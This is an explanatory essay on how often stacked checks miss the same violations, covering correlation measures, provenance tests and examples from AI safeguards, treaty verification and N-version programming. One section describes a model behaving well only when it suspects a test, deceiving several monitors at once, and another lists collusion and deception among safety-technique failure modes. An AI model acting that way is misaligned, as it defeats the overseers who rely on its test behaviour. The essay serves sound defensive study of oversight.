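# Estimating whether verification layers fail together: evidence from shared providers, design teams, training data and red-team results

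## Why the chance of a joint miss is not the product of the miss rates

Safety engineers, doctors and operators of AI systems often use several checks on the same thing, so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same cases. Two checks that each miss one violation in ten may together miss only one in a hundred, or they may still miss one in ten, and we can't tell which from records of how each performs alone. Coupling is the tendency of checks to miss the same cases more often than the product of their separate miss rates would imply.

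A check is anything that inspects a case and can catch a violation. In an AI system, the case may be a user's request, a model's answer, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take, such as deleting a database. The check may be a rule filter, which matches text against fixed patterns; a guard classifier, which is a model trained specifically to flag harmful text; a model judge, which is a general language model that reads the case and gives a verdict; or a human reviewer. Checks that work on the same cases are layers, and the set of layers is a stack. The same terms apply to international agreements on AI, where the case is a state's conduct and the violation might be a large undeclared training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers for verifying such agreements: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between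 chips, analog sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

A check misses when it lets a violation pass, and it raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless case. Its miss rate is the share of violations it misses, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Many stacks stop a case if any layer flags it. Such a stack lets a violation through only if every layer misses it, and the joint miss rate is the share of violations for which this happens.

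### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking checks is that their failure rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than the single technique's 1%.

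Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the chance that both miss a case only if the checks miss independently, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. Dung and Mai also consider the opposite extreme, in which ten techniques fail on exactly the same occasions. The chance that all ten fail is then still 10%, the same as for one technique alone, so the other nine add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that multiplies the miss rates of five defences to calculate what gets past all of them, with a comment flagging the independence assumption, and then discusses the conditions under which the calculation is wrong. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, uses the same product for the protective barriers of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Sakharov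 calls the assumption strong because two barriers may depend on the same sensor, power supply, software or maintenance procedure.

In May 1983, the gauges of a three-engined airliner flying from Miami to Nassau showed no oil in any engine. The crew told controllers that they suspected the gauges, since the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". That would have been true if the engines lost oil independently, but all three had been through the same maintenance procedure. The night before, a mechanic had fitted a new part to each engine, and all three parts lacked the same seals. The check that followed missed all three leaks because it ran each engine for ten seconds, and a leak of this kind takes at least thirty to appear. All three engines stopped in flight, and the crew restarted one in time to land.

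*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons why people in medicine keep assuming independence, fragile as the assumption is. It simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers report how each test performs alone. Much the same holds for the safeguards around language models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that developers normally evaluate each safeguard by itself, while advice to stack them rests on how dissimilar they look. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, lists as a key unanswered question whether the protections around AI agents fail independently enough for layering to give real assurance. The same question is open for the six layers in Baker and colleagues' report, which calls them "largely independent". Many of the technologies do not exist yet, so that description rests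 on an analysis of designs and on expert interviews, and nobody has counted joint misses.

### From two miss rates to one joint miss rate

For each case that really is a violation, let X₁ equal 1 if the first check misses it and 0 if the check catches it, and define X₂ the same way for the second check. Over all such cases, the average of X₁ is the first check's miss rate, p₁, and the average of X₂ is the second's, p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both checks miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J.

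The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is J − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, and for variables that take only the values 0 and 1 statisticians call this correlation phi (φ). A variable of that kind with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Putting these together and solving for J:

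J = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the formula this way for two language models that judge the same claims. The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is what coupling adds, and it is zero only when φ is zero. The formula is an identity that holds for any two checks, provided both inspect the same input, a condition Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. If the first layer rewrites a prompt before the second receives it, miss rates from side-by-side testing no longer apply to the stack.

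The table shows the counts for two checks that each miss 10% of 1,000 violations. It covers independent checks, checks that miss exactly the same violations, and a pair in between, with an observed joint miss rate of 4%.

| Of 1,000 violations | Independent | Observed | Fully coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Only the first misses | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the second misses | 90 | 60 | 0 |
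| Neither misses | 810 | 840 | 900 |
| φ | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Each check misses 100 violations in every column, so testing the checks separately would give the same two miss rates in all three. For the middle column, the formula is 0.04 = 0.01 + φ × 0.09, which gives φ = 0.33. This correlation is enough to quadruple the joint miss rate because φ is multiplied by 0.09, which is nine times the product 0.01. That ratio grows as the checks improve, so for a given φ, assuming independence underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checks are better. For two checks that each miss 1%, a φ of 0.33 gives a joint miss rate of 0.34%, which is 34 times what multiplication predicts.

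*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports another case, in which two model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Where nobody has measured φ, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) recommend trying a range of values in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. For two medical tests that each miss 10%, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 raise the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.2%, 5.5% and 7.8%.

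### The limits of the joint miss rate, and the ceiling on φ

The two miss rates limit J but do not determine it. Two checks cannot jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone, so J is never above the smaller of p₁ and p₂. J also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that number is positive. For example, if each check misses 70% of violations, at least 40% of violations must get past both. For decent checks the lower limit is zero, which they reach when each catches everything the other misses. Gorbett and colleagues point out how wide the range is. Checks that miss 10% and 5% of violations would jointly miss 0.5% if independent and 5% at worst, a tenfold difference with no change in the accuracy of either.

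These limits also restrict φ, in a way that can mislead. A correlation of 1 requires the two checks to miss exactly the same cases, and they cannot do that if one misses more cases than the other. Imagine one check that misses 2% of violations and another that misses 20%, including every case that the first misses. The coupling is as bad as it can be, since the weaker check adds nothing at all. Yet φ comes to only 0.29, less than in the 4% example, where the second check still catches most of what the first lets through. With p₁ as the smaller miss rate, the highest value that φ can take is

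φmax = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

and this equals 1 only when p₁ = p₂. The bottom of the scale is just as awkward: *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that φ reaches −1 only when the two rates add up to 1, and for two checks that each miss 10% it cannot go below −0.11.

Dividing φ by φmax gives a ratio that is 0 for independent checks and 1 for full coupling, whatever the miss rates. The ratio is the fraction of the distance J has moved from the product of the miss rates towards its upper limit. In the 4% example φmax is 1, so the ratio is again 0.33, and 4% is a third of the way from 1% to 10%. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, trace the ratio to the ecologist Cole and argue that φ alone is the wrong measure of dependence, because it partly measures whether the two rates are equal. They use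 the example of the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The φ between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, while Cole's coefficient is 0.83, although with so few deaths its 90% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

A medical example comes close to the worst case for coupled failures. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test missed 1 of the 10 cancers. If the second test had the same miss rate and failed independently, the two together would miss 1%. But the second test missed that same cancer and one other, so the pair missed 10%. Here φ is 0.67, which equals φmax for miss rates of 10% and 20%. With only ten cancers in the data, the interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 2% to 40%.

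### Four numbers for one pair of checks

Researchers report coupling in several units, each suited to a different question. The values below are for two layers that each miss 10% of cases and miss 4% of cases together.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)) | 0.33 | How closely do the misses of the two checks go together? |
| Conditional miss rate | J / p₁ | 40% | When the first check has missed a case, how often does the second miss it too? |
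| Multiplication-equivalent layers | ln J / ln g | 1.4 | How many independent layers would leak as much as this stack? |
| Effective number of votes | k / (1 + (k−1)φ) | 1.5 | If the checks voted, how many independent voters would carry as much information? |

The conditional miss rate is the easiest to grasp and the closest to what an operator wants to know. The second check misses 10% of violations when tested alone, but 40% of those that the first check has missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests finds fewer of the infected people whom the first has cleared.

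Yang devised the count of multiplication-equivalent layers to express a joint miss rate as the number of independent layers that would produce it. In the formula, g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). In the example g is 0.1, and 0.1 raised to the power 1.4 is 0.04, so the two checks together miss as much as 1.4 independent checks of the same quality would. The count equals the actual number of layers when they are independent, but when their misses overlap completely it falls to 1 only if their miss rates are equal. For the pair that misses 2% and 20% with complete overlap, the count is 1.42, slightly better than in the example, although the second check adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the count under complete overlap, ln(min p)/ln g, as a floor next to every count, and anyone comparing stacks should look for it.

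*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes its formula for the effective number of votes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. It applies the formula to panels of language models that decide by majority, with φ averaged over all pairs of judges. Kohli's φ covers false alarms as well as misses. The effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/φ, so at an average φ of 0.33, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about three independent voters.

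Treating 1.5 effective votes as 1.5 independent layers underestimates the leak. In the example, 1.5 independent layers would leak 3.2%, but the pair leaks 4%. For the two checks that each miss 1%, the φ of 0.33 still gives 1.5 effective votes, but the pair equals only 1.23 multiplication-equivalent layers and leaks about three times as much as 1.5 independent layers would.

### What a coupled second check is still worth

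A second check still helps whenever it catches anything that the first misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the gain from adding one as p₁ × (1 − the conditional miss rate). In the example, the first check alone misses 10% of violations and the pair misses 4%. The pair would miss only 1% if the checks failed independently, so coupling removes a third of the expected 9-point improvement.

Replacing the second check with an entirely independent one lowers the joint miss rate only if the new check misses fewer than 40% of violations, the current check's conditional miss rate. If the new check misses half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%, compared with 4% for the coupled pair. Gorbett and colleagues warn of this trade-off, and Yang found an example. On one set of agent actions, the rule filter missed 53% of those it should have blocked, so even if it were entirely independent, it would let through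 about half of what its partner missed.

In a stack where one objection is enough, adding a layer never raises the joint miss rate as long as it leaves the other layers' inputs alone, because the other layers can't outvote the check that caught the violation. Panels that vote are less dependable. Kohli's panel of nine did not meaningfully outperform its best member, because a majority of weaker judges that share an error can outvote a better judge that is right. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, puts a panel of 21 judge configurations at about 2.6 effective votes, though that panel still outperformed every one of its members.

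False alarms combine by the opposite rule from misses. A single mistaken objection blocks a harmless case, which gets through only if every layer passes it. Two independent checks that each flag 10% of harmless cases will together block 19% of them, while two fully coupled checks will block 10%. Coupling therefore increases joint misses but reduces false alarms. Among the Oxford patients without cancer, 18.9% would have had at least one positive result in two tests if the results were independent, but the actual share was 13.6%. The strength of coupling can also differ between misses and false alarms. In the Oxford data, φ was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without.

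All this reverses if a stack stops a case only when both checks object. A violation then escapes if either check misses it, and the second check reduces false alarms instead. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formulas for both rules, with one covariance term for infected animals and another for healthy ones. A measure of coupling therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the stack follows and which kind of error was counted.

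### Two sources of coupling

Counts of joint misses measure coupling but don't explain it, and two different explanations can produce the same counts. The first is a shared cause inside the checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a request in transliterated Telugu that neither the input filter nor the output filter can parse. Sakharov adds a term for such causes to the product of the barriers' failure rates, and notes that even a small term can dominate the total. Reliability engineers have a standard measure of these causes, the beta factor. In the running example, if a fault blinds both checks to 3.6% of violations and each check independently misses 6.7% of the rest, each check misses 10% overall and both miss the same 4%. The second explanation is that some cases are hard for every check, even if the checks have no link to each other. If a quarter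 of the violations are hard, and each check independently misses 40% of those and none of the easy ones, each check again misses 10% overall and both miss 16% of a quarter, or 4%. An operator can remove a shared fault by replacing one of the checks, but a replacement built by a different team will miss the hard cases just as the old check did. Yang tried to divide the coupling of real model judges between difficulty and a shared mechanism, and concluded that the data could not determine how much was due to each.

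## Finding out what two checks have in common

An operator who wants to remove a shared fault first has to find out what the checks share. Much of that work needs no test cases. For each pair of checks in the stack, an assessor goes through a list of features and marks each one as shared, different or unknown. The "unknown" entries show what to ask the vendor or test next. The list has to be short, because a stack of six checks has 15 pairs.

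### The inventory

| Shared feature | What reveals it | How it could produce a joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Contracts, invoices, the vendor's list of subcontractors | An outage or a policy change affects both checks on the same day |
| Base model | Model documentation, licences, tests of origin | Both checks inherit a blind spot from the same pretraining run |
| Hardware | Equipment lists, wiring and network diagrams | One flaw or one act of tampering disables both |
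| Authors | Code histories, design documents, staff lists | The same people overlook the same kind of violation twice |
| Specification | The written policy behind each check | Neither check looks for a violation that the policy leaves out |
| Training and tuning data | Dataset documentation, searches for overlapping text | Both checks learn the same wrong label, or never see a certain kind of violation |
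| Test set | Evaluation reports | Developers fix the misses that the test shows and leave the same gaps elsewhere |
| Operators | Access logs, shift schedules | One person sets both thresholds wrongly or switches both checks off |
| Information passed between checks | Data-flow diagrams, the prompt or screen that the second check receives | A reviewer who sees a first verdict of "safe" looks less closely |

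The routes in the last column are inferences from how checks work. A match shows that a joint miss could arise that way, but not how often it does. The number of matching rows is not a score, because one fact often produces several matches. For example, two judges from one provider may well run on the same servers, learn from the same tuning data and go through the same tests.

A check's provider is easy to identify, but its base model is harder, because the provider may have built the check on another company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they compared the mistakes of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They could look up the base architecture and size of the open models on one public leaderboard, but those details were often missing for the models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many proprietary systems.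 The missing details matter because they also found that models with the same developer or architecture agree more often when they are wrong. Providers can also replace the model behind an unchanged product name, so each entry in the inventory needs a version and a date.

Comparing the specifications of two checks takes little effort and can expose a gap that comparing models would miss. Suppose a company gives the same policy on dangerous agent actions to the person writing a rule filter and the person writing a model judge's prompt. If the policy covers deleting a database but not locking every user out of it, neither check is designed to flag the lockout, even though the two share no code, vendor or training data.

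A shared test set causes problems less directly. Two checks tuned against the same public benchmark may both do well on its violations and badly on others. Both reported miss rates would then be too low for real use. Anyone who multiplied them to estimate how often both checks fail would start from rates that are too low and also ignore the checks' tendency to fail together.

Information passed between checks is the one feature in the table that an assessor can switch on and off. The assessor can take the violations that the first check missed and hide that check's verdict from the human reviewer in a random half of them. If the reviewer misses more of these violations when the verdict is visible, the verdict is causing joint misses, and the operator can stop showing it.

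### Testing for a common origin

Vendors don't always say which model a check is built on, and some may not know. If the weights of both checks' models are available, statistical tests can answer part of the question. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they start as random values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models' weights trace back to separate random starts.

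Their method uses the fact that the order of hidden units in a neural network layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore have unrelated orderings, while a model made by fine-tuning another (training it further) keeps the original model's ordering. The test pairs the units of the two models to make each pair as similar as possible, then calculates the rank correlation between the paired units' positions. If most units pair with the unit in the same position in the other model, the models share an origin. The p-value is the probability that two models with separate starts would line up at least this well by chance. It is valid for any training data, as long as the training procedure treats all units in a layer alike.

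Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 gave extremely small p-values. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, descends from Llama 2. Anyone who tests many pairs needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% level about 7 of the 141 unrelated pairs would look related by chance.

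A vendor who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second test handles this by first matching the units according to how they respond to inputs. It also works between models with different architectures and can trace individual parts. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs and was near zero for every related pair, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

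Both tests need the weights of both models, which most sellers of closed products won't share, so an operator would have to arrange access for a third party. The tests also count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs. A clean result therefore rules out a common pretraining run, but not other reasons the models might fail together. A positive result establishes descent, but doesn't show how many of the parent model's blind spots survived later training.

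*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test whether one model was derived from another without access to the suspected derivative's weights. One of its motivating cases is a developer who suspects that a chat service runs on its model in breach of the licence. Meta's terms, for instance, require anyone who builds a product on Llama 3 to say so.

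The test relies on language models remembering recent training text better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so the order of the texts is specific to one training run. The tester samples texts from the first model's training record and obtains the probability the second model assigns to each. If later texts tend to get higher probabilities, the second model descends from that run. Some texts are more predictable than others, which adds noise, but the tester can reduce it by subtracting an unrelated model's scores for the same texts. On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models from the open Pythia and OLMo families, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases.

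Pythia's developers trained two versions of the model on the same large text collection, removing duplicates for only one. In the test, the version trained without duplicates has a clear correlation with its own training order, while the other version has almost no correlation with that order. The test detects a particular training run, so two checks that learned from the same texts in different orders will look unrelated.

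Another form of the test needs only text written by the second model. One variant requires several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the tester has to repeat perhaps the last 1% of the first model's training several times, reshuffling the data each time. A model judge that explains its verdicts might produce enough text for this, but a guard classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" produces very little usable text.

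The main obstacle is getting the training record. To show that two commercial checks descend from the same third model, an assessor has to test each check against that model's training data, listed in the order it was used. If the third model is closed, only its developer can supply this record. An operator who suspects that two vendors use the same closed model will therefore usually need the developer's cooperation, or a contract clause requiring the vendors to disclose which model they use.

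### Near-identical mistakes

Comparing two models' wrong answers requires neither their weights nor their training records. Kim and colleagues used HELM data on 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

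Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They were both wrong on about 3,100 of the 14,042 questions (22%), and chose different wrong answers on only about four of those. Their agreement over all questions was even higher, so they must have differed on fewer than 20. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. For comparison, two Llama models with a known relationship, one a version of the other that can also read images, agreed on 97% of their shared mistakes.

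The answers can't prove that the two products contain the same model or close relatives, although that is the obvious guess. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own fine-tuned descendants. Agreement above the random rate is even weaker evidence, because 97.5% of all pairs on HELM exceed it. An assessor should compare a suspicious pair with other pairs of similar accuracy, and treat an extreme result as a reason to question the vendors. In a case like this one, the reason for the similarity hardly matters to the operator of a stack, because the two models are almost one check on questions of this kind.

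The method needs some adapting for checks, because a check that passes a violation can be wrong in only one way. Two guard classifiers that miss the same case always give the same wrong answer, so their agreement provides no information about their origin. The assessor can get more detail by comparing numerical risk scores or written explanations, or by asking the models behind the checks multiple-choice questions.

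### Shared assumptions

Two checks can differ in every row of the inventory and still fail under the same condition. Dung and Mai looked for such conditions among seven AI safety techniques. They reasoned about how each technique would fare under each of seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

Three techniques that fit easily into current practice share almost all their failure modes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. In a variant with AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The last two have the same six failure modes in the table. Human feedback has all of these except collusion between AI systems, because no second AI takes part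 in the rating. All three techniques depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and all are at risk if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find patterns in a model's internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty, and then alter them. The table lists five failure modes for debate and two for representation engineering. They share only one, which is that a model may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai conclude that the combination deserves more research, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

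These results come from argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table disagree in places. In the table, iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, is not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave open in the table whether Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, would fail at extreme levels of capability, but count this as a failure mode in the text. Even when the condition behind a shared failure mode arises, two techniques may fail on different occasions, so a shared failure mode can't be converted into a value of φ.

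The seven techniques are ways of building safe systems rather than checks that inspect cases, but an assessor can use the same format for checks. The table would list a stack's checks down the side and the conditions that would defeat them across the top, such as an unfamiliar language, a violation spread over many small steps, or a false document that every check accepts as true. A condition that defeats every check matters more than several that each defeat one, because it can let a violation through the whole stack.

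### Shared test conditions

A model that fakes good behaviour could mislead many checks at once. If it suspects a test, it may behave well for as long as the test lasts. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, has found signs that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

If a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, every check that relied on its behaviour in the test would start from the same misleading evidence. An automated score, a model judge that reads the transcripts and a human who reviews the judge's work would all approve the model, even if they came from three different organisations. This is an inference about how checks could fail together.

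People can exploit the same weakness. Baker and colleagues consider whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement by testing a country's public AI products, and warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors by their prompts or internet addresses and give them well-behaved answers. Sending several teams through the same public website would not help much. The inventory should therefore record where each check gets its evidence, and whether the system or its owner could tell that a test was under way. A check on logs from ordinary use does not share this weakness with a laboratory test, though it may have others.

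### An inventory of six layers for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues propose six layers for verifying AI agreements. These make a good worked example because the report describes what each layer would run on. Each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement by itself, which involves confirming that a state ran the computations it declared, that these obeyed the rules, that its known data centres ran no others, and that it has no hidden data centres.

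| Layer | Relies on the inspected state's AI chips to report honestly? | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Yes | The chips' designers and manufacturers, cryptographic keys |
| Network taps | No | Devices that both sides have vetted, readable data, secured chips for analysis |
| Analog sensors | No | Power meters and similar devices, secured chips that re-run samples of the work |
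| Whistleblower programmes | No | Staff who know of a violation and are willing to report it |
| Interviews | No | Staff who know of a violation and can't hide it |
| National intelligence | No | Human sources, intercepted communications, hacking |

Only the first of the six layers uses the same chips to do the work and to report on it. A flaw in those chips would be hard to repair, since manufacturers usually can't fix hardware after making it, and replacing it could involve millions of chips. Using chips this way separates the first layer from the other five, but some less visible links between them remain.

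One of them is encryption. The first layer may use Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data. If this feature encrypts the traffic between chips, the network taps record data that inspectors can't read. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys within a protected environment, or leaving the feature off during regular operation.

Two layers can also be linked through the chips used for analysis. Inspectors who re-run part of a state's work may want chips of the same type as the state's own, and a backdoor in that type could then mislead both the first layer and the re-run. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger, and their remedies include having the state convert its code to run on chips that the inspectors trust, and imitating the state's chips in software. One of their interviewees warned that imitation takes about 10,000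 times as much computation, so it could only cover tiny samples.

Network taps and analog sensors both send their data to secured chips for analysis. Baker and colleagues don't say whether the two layers would use the same chips. The design suggests that if they did, someone who tampered with those chips could blind both layers. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running the analysis on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results. The proposal that all parties use identical, openly published device designs raises a similar concern. Publication makes the devices easier to vet, but any flaw the vetting missed would be present at every site.

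The first three layers also rely on the assumption that large-scale AI work happens on specialised chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if a state could train a powerful model on a huge network of consumer devices, all three might fail to detect it. They expect the layers that depend on people to do better in that case, since such a network would need many accomplices.

Whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence also share a weakness. A state could limit knowledge of a violation to a few trusted and closely watched people, leaving few potential whistleblowers, few interviewees with anything to hide and few human sources for foreign intelligence. Hundreds of people now work on a leading model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Automation could shrink those numbers, which would weaken all three layers together.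 National intelligence is the least likely to fail with the other two, because agencies can also intercept communications and break into computers.

Two checks can also depend on the same chip supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of keeping track of AI chips. Inspectors can visit data centres and count the chips, or the chips can report their own location. Both methods depend on a secure supply chain, because smuggled chips would never appear in the inspectors' count and a chip that left the factory without proper safeguards could report a false location. Baker and colleagues describe a related case, chips that block forbidden work. Before relying on such chips, inspectors would have to find the factories that make AI chips and perhaps the older data centres too, probably using human sources and satellite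 images. Baker and colleagues therefore call this mechanism only partly redundant with the other ways of ruling out hidden data centres.

Some links between checks make joint misses less likely. Sabotaging a chip design requires people to take part, and one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees said a design change normally goes through several levels of approval. Each participant is a potential whistleblower, so the personnel layers can expose an attack on the technical ones. An inventory of links should record whether each one makes joint misses more or less likely.

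Judging by their designs, the six layers appear to form three clusters: the chips' own features, the two external monitoring systems, and the three layers that depend on people. A network tap and a whistleblower programme have fewer ways to fail together than a whistleblower programme and a series of interviews. The description of the layers as "largely independent" may still be right, but it most needs testing within each cluster.

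Nuclear inspectors have long had to choose measures that back each other up. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved nuclear material. According to the 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors normally apply dual measures where the material is difficult to verify again. A sensible standard is that no single fault or act of tampering should disable both measures. The glossary's definition doesn't state that standard or say how different the measures must be, so an assessor has to apply it device by device. Two seals of the same design would fail, because a person who had learned to open one could open the other. A seal and a camera would pass unless they shared a hidden part. The glossary describes unattended monitoring systems whose sensors connect to a cabinet containing the power supply, data recorder and communications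 equipment. Two different sensors wired to the same cabinet could both stop reporting at once.

The IAEA also sometimes shares equipment with the state or plant operator it inspects. When it does, it requires written arrangements that set out how both will use the equipment and what extra measures will keep the agency's conclusions independent. An AI agreement would need similar documents for network taps that both sides had vetted, and an assessor could take several rows of the inventory from those documents.

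## Shared design teams and shared specifications

The inventory lists authors and specifications in separate rows because an operator can change one without the other. For example, a new team may write the second check from the same policy the first team used. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether having separate authors is enough to make programs fail separately. Their argument concerns N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a program to the same specification and the finished system runs all the programs on every input. Many of these systems take a majority vote, while others react to any disagreement. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the results differed. A dangerous error could get through only if both programs made it, as in a verification stack where one layer's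 objection is enough.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, works out which of 15 conditions hold (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

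All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 values, and a program failed on an input if it crashed or any value differed from the output of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

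To calculate what independence would predict, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives the chance that no program fails on an input. Adding up the chances that one particular program fails while the other 26 succeed gives the chance of exactly one failure. Whatever probability remains, P, is the chance that two or more fail together. Over a million inputs this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that repeats the calculation. The real number was ten times higher. With K as the observed number of joint failures and n as the number of inputs, the test statistic is

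z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

It expresses the excess in standard deviations. Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 in only 1% of experiments, and here it was 100.51.

Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Program 20 would have added nothing as a backup for program 8, even though φ is only 0.59, the highest value their unequal failure rates allow. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

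Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so shared teaching at one university can't explain the overlap. In one common fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and at that precision different angles can have equal cosines. Other programmers, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

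The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, yet it made programs fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. A mistake shared by two programs can therefore cause hardly any joint failures or a complete overlap, depending on the code around it. An assessor who finds the same error in the design of two checks still has to count how often both miss the same cases.

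### The dispute

The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that programs in one of them had failed on 27% of inputs, though the tests may have been harder. They added that an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a Virginia student with none.

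The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's latest was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA document was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

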